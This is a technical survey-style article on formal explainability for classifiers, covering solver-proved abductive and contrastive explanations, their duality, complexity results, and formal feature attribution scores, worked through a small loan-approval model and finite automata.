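# Formal feature attribution and background knowledge in explanations of classifier decisions

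## Feature attribution and explanations proved by a solver

Feature attribution explains a single decision of a machine-learning model. The model sorts an input into a class based on its features, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure. An attribution method gives each feature a number for how much it counted towards the outcome. Feature attribution is part of explainable AI, the study of how to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people.

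The best-known attribution tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate feature scores from the model's outputs on a sample of inputs, which proves nothing about inputs outside the sample. Since 2018, a rival approach called formal explainability has translated models into logical constraints and used automated solvers to prove which features suffice for a decision. Formal feature attribution scores each feature by the share of these proved explanations that contain it. The proofs cover every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband, so background knowledge that rules these out changes both the explanations and the scores.

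### Classifiers, instances and two forms of explanation

A classifier assigns each input one of a finite number of classes. The features are numbered 1 to *m*, and feature *i* takes its values from a domain $D_i$, such as {yes, no}, the whole numbers, or a set of job categories. The feature space $\mathbb{F} = D_1 \times \dots \times D_m$ contains all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur in practice. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the set of classes. An instance is the input $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ whose classification someone wants to explain, together with its predicted class $\kappa(\mathbf{v})$.

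For example, a lender's model might use four yes-or-no features: proof of income (*a*), a guarantor (*b*), collateral (*c*) and a long credit history (*d*). It approves a loan if and only if the applicant has proof of income and at least one of the other three, so it approves seven of the sixteen points in the feature space. Why does it approve an applicant who has *a*, *b* and *c* but not *d*?

Feature selection explains a decision by naming a subset of the features, say {a, b}. The subset can be read as a rule, such as "anyone with proof of income and a guarantor gets approval", which makes a prediction about other applicants that someone could check. Feature attribution gives every feature a number and so ranks them, but it is harder to say what the numbers predict.

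### How LIME, SHAP and Anchors work from samples

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced LIME. LIME makes variants of the instance by changing some of its feature values, runs the classifier on each variant, and fits a sparse linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the instance. Features with large coefficients count as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in this procedure, but the loan model shows a limit that more sampling would not remove. An unweighted least-squares fit to all sixteen possible applicants gives proof of income a coefficient of 7/8 and each of the other features 1/8. These coefficients correctly summarize average effects, but they give the credit history that this applicant lacks the same importance as the guarantor and the collateral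 that the applicant has. No linear formula can express that either the guarantor or the collateral would suffice without the other. LIME's weighting would change the coefficients, but the model would still be linear.

SHAP, the tool from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP treats features as the players, and the value of a set of features is the model's expected output when those features are fixed to the instance's values. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in expected output when that feature is fixed, taken over all orders in which the features can be fixed one after another. Four features have 24 orders, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so exact averaging soon becomes infeasible. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model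 predictions* (2016) describes averaging over a small sample of orders instead. A variant called Kernel SHAP uses a regression much like LIME's, which reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model. The expected outputs are usually estimates too, and the sampling methods assume that the features are independent.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, also built a feature-selection tool called Anchors. *Anchors* (2018) describes an anchor as a rule of high precision, meaning that a large share of the inputs that match it (under some distribution of inputs) get the same class as the instance. The tool estimates that share by sampling. The Alan Turing Institute lists the extensive sampling among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to cut continuous features into intervals. In the paper's user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on unseen inputs more precisely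 and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations. The abstract rightly puts the word "sufficient" in quotation marks, because an input that matches an anchor can still get a different class.

A set of fixed values is sufficient only if every input that shares them gets the same decision, so a single exception disproves sufficiency. In the loan example, if only proof of income is fixed, eight kinds of applicant match and the model approves seven of them, a precision of 87.5%. The exception is the applicant with proof of income and nothing else, and five random draws miss that applicant about half the time. In a larger model with thirty free yes-or-no features and one exception among their roughly one billion combinations, a million random draws would miss the exception with a probability of 99.9%. Sampling can therefore show that a rule's precision is probably above 99%,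 but it cannot show that the precision is 100% unless the sample includes every matching input.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a small decision tree. Fixing one of its three features preserves the class in 15 of the 16 matching inputs, so that feature alone passes a 93% threshold without being sufficient. The paper is about how to find sets of features that are almost sufficient, because they can be much shorter than fully sufficient ones. Unlike Anchors, its method calculates the probability over the whole feature space, assuming that features are independent and all values equally likely.

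### What it means for an explanation to be sound

An explanation is sound if it is true of the model for every input it covers. For a selected set of features, this means that any input with these values gets this class. The set {a} is unsound as an explanation of the approval because it matches both the successful applicant and someone the model turns down. Izza and colleagues criticize heuristic explainers, which estimate explanations from samples, for this flaw. If the same explanation matches an approved and a declined loan, the declined applicant learns nothing from it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that this cannot happen with a sufficient set, since every input that matches the set gets the class it guarantees.

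An explanation may cover less than the whole feature space. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines one version of its explanations over the feature space and another over a given sample of the model's behaviour. The second is weaker, but it is quick to check even for a very complex model, since a program only has to go through the rows of the sample. If the sample lacks the applicant with proof of income alone, {a} is a sound explanation of the sample, but the next such applicant is a counterexample to it as an explanation of the model.

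With a numerical score, the difficulty starts earlier, because it is unclear what would make the score false. If a tool gives collateral a score of 1/8, the score implies nothing about any other applicant. One can test whether the tool's estimate is close to the quantity it estimates, for instance whether a SHAP run comes near the exact Shapley value. But this does not show whether the exact value is a good measure of importance, which Létoffé and colleagues dispute. One can also require the scores to agree with something provable about the model, for example that a feature which plays no part in any explanation should score zero. This requirement is reasonable, but someone has to choose it, since it does not follow from the notion of a score in the way that the rule follows from the notion of a sufficient set.

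### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A set *X* of features is a sufficient set if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the predicted class whatever the other features are:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing. An abductive explanation (AXp) answers the question "why this class?" with a sufficient set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any one of them were removed.

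A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers "why not another class?". It is a smallest-by-inclusion set *Y* of features whose change can change the class, which means that *Y* satisfies

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \;\wedge\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

and no smaller set inside *Y* does. The condition asks only that some new values for the features in *Y* work. It does not ask that all of them do. Any other class will serve as well, though *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition adapts easily to one particular target class. A CXp also describes an adversarial example, an input altered in a few places so that the model changes its answer, as Létoffé and colleagues point out.

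The table lists several sets of features. For each set, it shows how many applicants the model approves among those who share the successful loan applicant's values for those features.

| Features fixed | Matching applicants | Approved | Sufficient? | AXp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| a, b | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| a, c | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
| a, d | 4 | 3 | no | no |
| b, c | 4 | 2 | no | no |
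| a | 8 | 7 | no | no |
| none | 16 | 7 | no | no |

So the approval has two AXps, {a, b} and {a, c}. The CXps are {a} and {b, c}: the applicant would lose the loan by losing the proof of income, or by losing the guarantor and the collateral together. Losing only one of those two would change nothing. The credit history appears in neither list. Fixing it means fixing its absence, which cannot help to secure an approval, and changing it would give the applicant a credit history, which cannot cost anybody a loan. A feature that occurs in at least one AXp of the instance is relevant; *d* is irrelevant. (That is a fact about this applicant and not about the model. For somebody with proof of income and a credit history and nothing else, *d* is indispensable.)

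These notions have several names because several groups arrived at them within a short time. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called the sufficient sets "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic, and described an anchor as a probabilistic extension of them. They compiled a probabilistic classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests the features in a fixed order and always returns the same class as the original, and read the explanations off it. One of their models predicted the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from sixteen votes, with 91% accuracy. The classification of one Republican had 30 PI-explanations, the shortest with nine votes. The method's weakness is that the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

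Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, queried a solver directly instead of using the diagram. They called their explanations "abductive" after abduction, the branch of logic that looks for hypotheses from which an observation follows. They returned to the congressional votes with four small neural networks and got explanations of three to five votes, where the earlier classifier had needed nine. They count this in favour of their approach, but the shorter explanations reflect the networks and are little evidence for the solver, because both methods would choose from the same list of AXps if applied to the same model and instance.

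Darwiche and Hirth then called an AXp a sufficient reason, and defined the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". One of their examples, a college's decision to admit an applicant named Greg, has the same logical form as the loan decision. The complete reason for the loan is "proof of income, and a guarantor or collateral". They also show that if a model's decisions and features are all yes-or-no, changing any characteristic that occurs in every sufficient reason, with all else equal, reverses the decision. In the loan example, the only such characteristic is the proof of income.

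### From a classifier to a proof

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. To use either, one writes the classifier as constraints that hold exactly when the output variable has the class that the model would give. With *p* for approval, five constraints capture the loan model:

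- if *p*, then *a*
- if *p*, then *b* or *c* or *d*
- if *a* and *b*, then *p*
- if *a* and *c*, then *p*
- if *a* and *d*, then *p*

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the solver looks for a counterexample, an assignment that satisfies the constraints together with the set's fixed values and "not *p*". For {a, b}, the third constraint forces *p*, which contradicts "not *p*". No such assignment exists, so {a, b} is sufficient. For {a} alone, the solver finds an assignment with *a* true and the rest false, which is the applicant that random draws are likely to miss. Whenever a set is not sufficient, the solver returns an input that anyone can run through the model.

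A solver can answer the same question even when no sample could cover every input. Ignatiev and colleagues give a toy model that takes two integers and returns 2 if both are zero or negative, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the model returns 1, and either number alone is an AXp. The solver proves this for all of the infinitely many values the other number could take. For neural networks, they encode the model as linear inequalities. A typical unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the encoding gives each unit a yes-or-no variable for the sign of the sum and uses that variable to constrain the output. The solver's guarantee applies to these constraints, and it carries over to the model to the extent that the encoding is faithful.

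Finding one AXp takes a single pass over the features. Start with all of them fixed. Take the first feature, ask the solver whether the set without it is still sufficient, and drop the feature if so. Then do the same with the next. In the loan example, in alphabetical order:

1. Without *a*, the set {b, c, d} is not sufficient, so *a* stays.
2. Without *b*, the set {a, c, d} is sufficient, so *b* goes.
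3. Without *c*, only {a, d} remains, which is not sufficient, so *c* stays.
4. Without *d*, the set {a, c} is sufficient, so *d* goes.

The result is {a, c}, after four solver calls for four features. One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. If the procedure cannot drop a feature from a set, it therefore cannot drop that feature after the set has shrunk.

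Izza and colleagues stress that this reasoning fails when the fixed features only have to give the class with high probability, rather than guarantee it. In the table above, fixing *a* alone gives approval in seven of eight cases, but fixing *a* and *d* gives it in only three of four, so {a} passes a threshold of 80% and the larger set {a, d} fails it. With a threshold below 100%, one pass can therefore end with a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though two could be removed together. This happened rarely in their experiments.

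The order in which the procedure tries features determines which AXp it finds. If it had tried *c* before *b*, it would have returned {a, b}. Ignatiev and colleagues saw this effect with images of handwritten digits. When the procedure tried pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the picture and kept the bottom, an explanation they call correct from the logical perspective but unhelpful to some users. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave a more natural picture. On tabular data with 9 to 32 features, their prototype took under a second on average to find one AXp for networks with one hidden layer of at most twenty units. The AXps kept about 60% of the features.

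### Which models make it easy

The pass makes one check per feature, so its running time depends on how hard each check is. For some families of models, a check needs no general-purpose solver. The loan model, for example, is monotone, meaning that an extra asset never hurts an applicant. So {a, b} is sufficient if and only if the model approves the worst case, an applicant with only *a* and *b*, which takes one run of the model to check.

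A linear classifier adds up one contribution per feature and compares the total with a threshold. It allows the same check, which sets every free feature to the value that counts most against the decision and tests whether the total still clears the threshold. A smallest AXp can be found by sorting the features by how far changing each could move the total against the decision, then fixing them from the largest down until the rest cannot overturn it. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) does this in log-linear time, little more than the time it takes to sort a list. The result covers naive Bayes classifiers, for which the earlier compilation method could take exponential time.

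According to Izza and colleagues, computing one AXp takes polynomial time for naive Bayes classifiers, decision trees, monotone classifiers, decision diagrams and certain logical circuits. The task is computationally hard for decision lists, decision sets and random forests, but solvers are efficient in practice. Much the same holds for other tree ensembles. For neural networks, the task is also hard in theory, and as of 2022 it was too slow in practice for all but small networks.

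### Each kind of explanation determines the other

AXps and CXps answer opposite questions, and either collection can be reconstructed from the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. The AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

Every sufficient set of features shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation (CXp). A CXp is a minimal set of features that can be changed, with all others fixed, to change the class. Suppose a sufficient set *X* and a CXp *Y* had no feature in common. By the definition of a CXp, some input differs from the instance only in *Y* and has a different class. But that input agrees with the instance on all of *X*, so it must have the same class, which is a contradiction.

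For the other direction, suppose that *X* hits every CXp. Then the features outside *X* contain no CXp, so no change to them can change the class, which means that *X* is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. The same argument with the roles of AXps and CXps exchanged proves the second half.

*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the result in these steps for a more general setting where some values of the instance are missing. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) mentions another proof, which uses a known duality between the minimal contradictory parts of a formula and the minimal repairs that remove the contradiction. Both go back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding faulty components in machines.

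In the loan example, the CXps are {a} and {b, c}. A set that hits both must contain *a* and either *b* or *c*, so the minimal ones are {a, b} and {a, c}. In the other direction, *a* alone hits both {a, b} and {a, c}, and so do *b* and *c* together, which gives the original CXps.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the proposition that a feature occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp, so relevance is the same whether it is defined by AXps or CXps. Each feature in an AXp must be the only member of that AXp that occurs in some CXp, because otherwise it could be removed from the AXp. The same argument with AXps and CXps swapped proves the converse.

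Decision trees show why the duality is useful. For each leaf whose class differs from the instance's, the features on which the instance departs from the path to that leaf form a candidate, and the candidates that contain no smaller candidate are the CXps. There are at most as many CXps as leaves, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that they can all be computed in polynomial time. The same is not true of AXps, because there can be vastly more of them. If an instance has ten CXps of two features each with no overlap, each AXp consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 1,024 AXps.

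Ignatiev and colleagues also use hitting sets to find an AXp with as few features as possible. Their procedure proposes a set, uses the solver to look for a counterexample, and records which of the free features the counterexample changed. The next proposal is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each recorded group of changes. For the loan, the proposals might be the empty set, {a}, {b}, and then {a, b}, for which the solver finds no counterexample. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The gain was modest. The average explanation shrank from 4.56 features to 3.46 on the congressional votes and from 5.15 to 4.86 on a breast-cancer dataset. On three of the twelve datasets, the procedure did not get through all the instances in half an hour.

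Even a shortest AXp only partly answers the original question about the loan. An applicant who receives {a, b} learns that income and a guarantor were enough, but not that the collateral would have done just as well as the guarantor, or that nothing could have replaced the proof of income. The explanation includes the guarantor rather than the collateral only because of the order of the pass.

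## Scoring features by how many abductive explanations contain them

A decision can have several AXps, and the definition of an AXp doesn't determine which one to show. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with another lender. Its model approves anyone who is over 20 and borrows for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three AXps: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender shows only {age, purpose}, the applicant cannot tell whether credit score mattered more than age.

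The credit score and the bank balance tie for the shortest AXp, so choosing by length would not identify a single explanation. Showing every AXp is practical when there are three, but Shih and colleagues found thirty for one member of Congress. Another option is to summarize the list by counting how many AXps contain each feature.

### FFA and weighted FFA

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature as the share of the instance's AXps that contain it. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps of the instance, the FFA of feature $i$ is

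$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

The loan applicant with proof of income (*a*), a guarantor (*b*) and collateral (*c*), but no long credit history (*d*), has two AXps, {a, b} and {a, c}. Proof of income is in both, so its FFA is 1. The guarantor and the collateral are each in one of the two, so each has an FFA of 1/2. Credit history is in neither, so its FFA is 0.

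*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* defined the "explanatory importance" of a feature as its frequency among all AXps before the idea was named formal feature attribution. Biradar and colleagues trace the same count, under the name "hit rate", to the 2020 work on naive Bayes classifiers.

Yu and colleagues raise an objection to their own definition, which is that it ignores the length of the AXps. A feature that occurs in many AXps of two features is arguably more important than one that occurs in equally many AXps of ten. Their weighted FFA takes this into account:

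$$\mathrm{wffa}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{X \in \mathbb{A},\; i \in X} \frac{1}{|X|}$$

Weighted FFA gives each AXp one unit of credit, splits it equally among the features in the AXp, and averages each feature's credit over all AXps. In the loan example, *a* gets half a unit from each of the two AXps, so its weighted FFA is 1/2. The guarantor and the collateral each get half a unit from one AXp and nothing from the other, which averages to 1/4, and *d* again gets 0.

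The weighted scores of all features add up to 1, whereas the plain scores add up to the average length of an AXp, which is 2 for the loan. Both versions rank the features in the same order if all AXps are equally long. The rankings differ for the other lender's applicant. Each of the four features occurs in one of the three AXps, so all have an FFA of 1/3, but the weighted FFA is 1/3 for the credit score and the bank balance and 1/6 for age and purpose. Biradar and colleagues suggest that the credit score is more relevant than age because it suffices by itself, but plain FFA gives both the same score.

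### A model that predicts income

Yu and colleagues demonstrate FFA on a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of several small decision trees. Their model has three trees and is trained on a simplified version of the "adult" dataset, a standard set of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The instance is a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week and whose relationship entry is "not in family". The trees output −0.1089, −0.2404 and −0.0580, and because the total is negative, the model predicts the lower income.

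The decision has exactly two AXps: {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, where Status is marital status. With education and hours fixed, the highest possible total is 0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010, just below zero. A slightly different set of weights would make {Education, Hours} no longer an AXp and change the scores, even if it hardly changed the model's predictions.

Education has an FFA of 1, Status and Hours have 1/2, and the other three features have 0. LIME and SHAP both give weight to Relationship, which occurs in neither AXp, and neither shows that Education matters most. The duality between AXps and CXps supports ranking Education first. The CXps are {Education} and {Status, Hours}, so Education is the only feature that can change the prediction by itself.

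LIME and SHAP measure how a feature affects the model's output. A feature can affect the output without being indispensable to any explanation, so their scores are not necessarily miscalculated.

### How hard it is to tell whether a score is zero

A feature's FFA is above zero exactly when the feature is relevant, since both mean that at least one AXp contains it. An FFA of 1 means that every AXp contains the feature, so by duality the feature alone is a CXp, which a single solver call can test. Testing for an FFA of zero is much harder, because the next AXp a solver finds could contain the feature even if none of the earlier ones did.

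Complexity theory makes the difference precise. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, a satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, $\Sigma_2^P$, contains questions for which a "yes" still has a short certificate, but checking it may require a solver for NP questions. A typical question in $\Sigma_2^P$ is whether some choice works against every possible response.

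*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* uses a set *X* containing feature *t* as a certificate that *t* is relevant. The certificate is valid if *X* is sufficient and *X* without *t* is not. *X* may contain superfluous features, but shrinking it to an AXp never removes *t*, because no subset of *X* without *t* is sufficient. Checking one set takes two solver calls, but with twenty features, 524,288 sets contain *t*, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

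This difficulty arises even for DNF classifiers, a simple type of model. A DNF classifier is a list of conditions joined by "or", each of which joins feature values by "and". The loan model is an example: *a* and *b*, or *a* and *c*, or *a* and *d*. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) proves that relevance for DNF classifiers is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, or at least as hard as every question at the second level. The proof starts from the question of whether a given constraint belongs to some minimal contradictory set of constraints, which was already known to be that hard. An AXp is similar to such a set because its fixed values contradict the assumption that the class is different, and no smaller selection of them does.

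Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks can all represent DNF formulas, so relevance is at least as hard for them. Anyone who could compute an exact FFA could decide relevance by comparing the result with zero, which is why Yu and colleagues expect exact FFA to be expensive. They state the same lower bound for deciding whether an FFA exceeds a given threshold above 0 and up to 1. (At a threshold of exactly 1 this cannot be right, since no share exceeds 1 and the answer is always no.)

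The loan model is also monotone, so finding one AXp takes only one run of the model per feature. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for monotone classifiers. The proof takes a formula that may or may not be satisfiable and builds a classifier from it. The classifier has two features for each variable of the formula, one for "true" and one for "false", and one extra feature, *e*. It approves any input that has both features of some variable, and any input that has *e* and whose other features satisfy the formula.

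When the input has every feature, an AXp that contains *e* cannot contain both features of a variable, because those two would suffice without *e*. The AXp therefore gives each variable at most one value, and these values satisfy the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment leads to such an AXp. So *e* is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For decision trees, deciding whether a feature is relevant takes only polynomial time, because the CXps are easy to list and relevance can be determined from them. Computing an exact FFA still requires counting the AXps. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* counts the AXps without listing them by using model counting, which counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. This approach was practical in many cases.

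### Three indices and their axioms

At the same time as Yu and colleagues, Biradar and colleagues independently derived the same two scores, up to scale, from the theory of voting power. In a parliament, a minimal winning coalition is a group of parties that has a majority and would lose it if any one of them left. An AXp is the same kind of set, with features instead of parties and sufficiency instead of a majority. Game theorists had already proposed ways to score each party from a list of minimal winning coalitions.

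The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a party. In the loan example, the counts are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and dividing them by the number of AXps gives the FFA. The Deegan-Packel index sums the reciprocals of those coalitions' sizes. In the example, the sums are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and dividing them by the number of AXps gives the weighted FFA.

Biradar and colleagues add a Responsibility index, based on a measure of causal strength. A feature's score is one divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains it, or zero if no AXp does. Both AXps of the loan have two features, so *a*, *b* and *c* all get 1/2. The proof of income therefore scores the same as the guarantor, even though the collateral could replace the guarantor and nothing could replace the proof of income.

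| Feature | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of income (*a*) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor (*b*), collateral (*c*) | 1/2 each | 1/4 each | 1/2 each |
| Credit history (*d*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other lender: credit score, bank balance | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| Other lender: age, purpose | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | 1/2 each |

All three indices satisfy Symmetry, which means that renumbering the features does not change their scores, and Null Feature, which means that a feature in no AXp scores zero. Other axioms separate them:

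- Minimal Monotonicity compares one feature in two cases, which may involve different inputs and models. If all the AXps that contain it in one case also occur in the other, its score in the other case must be at least as high. If the same AXps contain it in both, its scores must be equal.
- Efficiency fixes the sum of all features' scores. The fixed sum may depend on the instance and the model.
- Minimum Size Monotonicity requires that a feature's score never falls when the smallest AXp that contains it gets smaller.
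- Unit Efficiency gives a score of 1 to a feature if the only AXp that contains it is the feature by itself.
- Contraction allows several relevant features to be treated as one. The merged feature must not score more than its parts did together, and it must score exactly as much if the parts form the smallest AXp for each of them.

The Holler-Packel index is the only one that satisfies Symmetry, Null Feature, Minimal Monotonicity and an Efficiency axiom requiring the scores to add up to the sum, over all features, of the number of AXps containing each feature. If the scores must instead add up to the number of AXps, the Deegan-Packel index is the only one that satisfies the axioms. The Responsibility index is the only one that satisfies Symmetry, Null Feature and the last three axioms in the list. In the loan example, for instance, merging *a* and *b* produces a feature that suffices alone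 and scores 1, the sum of their separate scores of 1/2.

These theorems support the Deegan-Packel index better than the Holler-Packel index. The Holler-Packel theorem requires the scores to add up to the sum of the Holler-Packel indices, which comes close to assuming the answer. The sum in the Deegan-Packel theorem has an independent rationale, since it means that each AXp contributes one unit of credit.

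The theorems also do not hold for FFA and weighted FFA, which divide the indices by the number of AXps. Suppose the loan applicant also had a long credit history. Then {a, d} would be a third AXp, but {a, b} would still be the only one that contains the guarantor, so Minimal Monotonicity requires the guarantor's score to stay the same. Its Holler-Packel index stays at 1, but its FFA falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and its weighted FFA from 1/4 to 1/6. The division does not change how features rank within one decision, but it makes comparisons between applicants unreliable.

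Biradar and colleagues prove that if the scores must always add up to 1, no method of scoring from AXps satisfies Symmetry, Null Feature and Minimal Monotonicity together. For example, if {1} is the only AXp of a decision, feature 1 must score 1, and if {2} is the only AXp, feature 2 must score 1. When a decision has both AXps, Minimal Monotonicity requires both features to keep their scores, which then add up to 2.

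Biradar and colleagues leave an empirical comparison of the three indices to future work, but one of their experiments gives some evidence of how they differ. On Compas, a dataset of criminal-risk scores from Florida, they built a classifier that decides by race on realistic inputs and by two made-up features on unrealistic ones. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices both ranked race first for 84.5% of the test inputs. The Responsibility index did so for 92.1%, but it also ranked each of the made-up features first for about 60%, because it produces many ties.

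### Properties that the Deegan-Packel score lacks

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, compare these indices with other measures of voting power. If the AXps are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, FFA ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1, which seems wrong because feature 1 suffices alone. Conversely, the Responsibility index can wrongly rank a feature that occurs in a single AXp of size two above one that occurs in ten AXps of size three. The Deegan-Packel score gives the order they consider right in both cases, and they say that simple counterexamples to it are harder to find, but they list efficiency, symmetry and consistency with duality as properties it lacks.

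The first two failures matter little for weighted FFA because they concern the general Deegan-Packel formula, which can take any function that assigns values to sets of features. Efficiency here means that the scores add up to the value of the full feature set minus the value of the empty set. Symmetry, which differs from the axiom about renumbering, means that two features get the same score if they add the same value to every set of other features.

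The counterexample to symmetry uses an artificial value function under which a set of features is worth 1 if adding any one missing feature would make it sufficient. If a set is instead worth 1 when it is sufficient, two interchangeable features always get the same weighted FFA, because swapping them leaves the list of AXps unchanged. The weighted scores also add up to 1.

Consistency with duality, a more serious matter, requires that the ranking stay the same when one counts CXps instead of AXps. In lending terms, the counterexample is a model that approves an applicant with proof of income (a) and either a guarantor (b) or both collateral (c) and a long credit history (d). For someone with all four, the AXps are {a, b} and {a, c, d}, and the CXps are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

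| Feature | FFA | Same share among CXps | Weighted FFA | Same score from CXps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| *b* | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *c* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| *d* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Weighted FFA ranks the proof of income above the guarantor when computed on the AXps, but the same calculation on the CXps produces a tie. Plain FFA does worse on the CXps, giving the guarantor twice the share of the proof of income, even though this applicant would be refused the loan if only the proof of income were missing, but not if only the guarantor were. The AXps and CXps contain the same information, since each list determines the other.

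Two other voting indices, Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf, give identical scores either way. Both are defined over all sufficient sets in which a feature is critical, minimal or not, so computing them may require going through exponentially many sets. The Shapley-Shubik version is the corrected SHAP score.

### Whether FFA is unbiased

A finite automaton reads a word one character at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word depending on the state in which it ends. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) treat an automaton as a classifier whose features are the positions in the word. They describe FFA as an "unbiased" measure of how the features influence the decision.

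One of their automata accepts four patterns: "abc" followed by one or more d's; "ab", then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's; "b", one or more c's, then "da"; and "b" followed by one or more c's. It rejects "accc". If the characters outside the explanation can change but the word's length can't, the AXps are the position sets {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Every accepted word that starts with *a* has *b* in second place, so starting with "ac" is enough for rejection. An *a* in first place and a *c* in fourth are also enough, because the accepted four-letter words that start with *a* end in *d* or *e*. Position 1 has an FFA of 1, positions 2 and 4 have 1/2, and position 3 has 0, which matches the loan example.

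Finding one AXp takes polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each character leads to at most one next state. If the language is given as a regular expression and each free character may be replaced by any string, the task is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. On average, the test words had 50 AXps and 255 CXps, and an AXp contained 11 characters. The experiments measured speed, not whether the explanations mean anything to people, so they don't show whether "unbiased" is accurate.

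The word is apt in one respect. A single AXp depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features, whereas the complete list does not. But FFA also counts each minimal set once, whatever its size, and this is a choice with consequences. In another example from the same paper, a word describes a path through a maze, and the automaton accepts it if the path reaches the exit without hitting a wall. One rejected path of 13 moves has eight AXps:

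{13}, {8, 9}, {8, 10}, {10, 11}, {9, 11}, {7, 11}, {11, 12}, {8, 11}

Move 11 occurs in five of the eight AXps, so its FFA is 5/8, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues call it the most important move. Move 13 has an FFA of only 1/8, the lowest score above zero. Yet its direction alone guarantees rejection, because every path of 13 moves that ends with the same step fails. The Responsibility index and a count of CXps would both rank move 13 first. The minimal hitting sets of the AXps are the three CXps {8, 11, 13}, {9, 10, 11, 13} and {7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13}. All three contain move 13, so any correction to this path must change its last step. The third CXp leaves move 11 unchanged.

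A feature's FFA also depends on how the data encode the facts. Suppose the lender in the original loan example records the collateral in two fields that always agree, and accepts either. The AXps are then {a, b} and one for each collateral field, so the guarantor's FFA drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although its role is unchanged. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can produce a very large number of redundant AXps. They discard these using each explanation's coverage, the set of inputs it explains.

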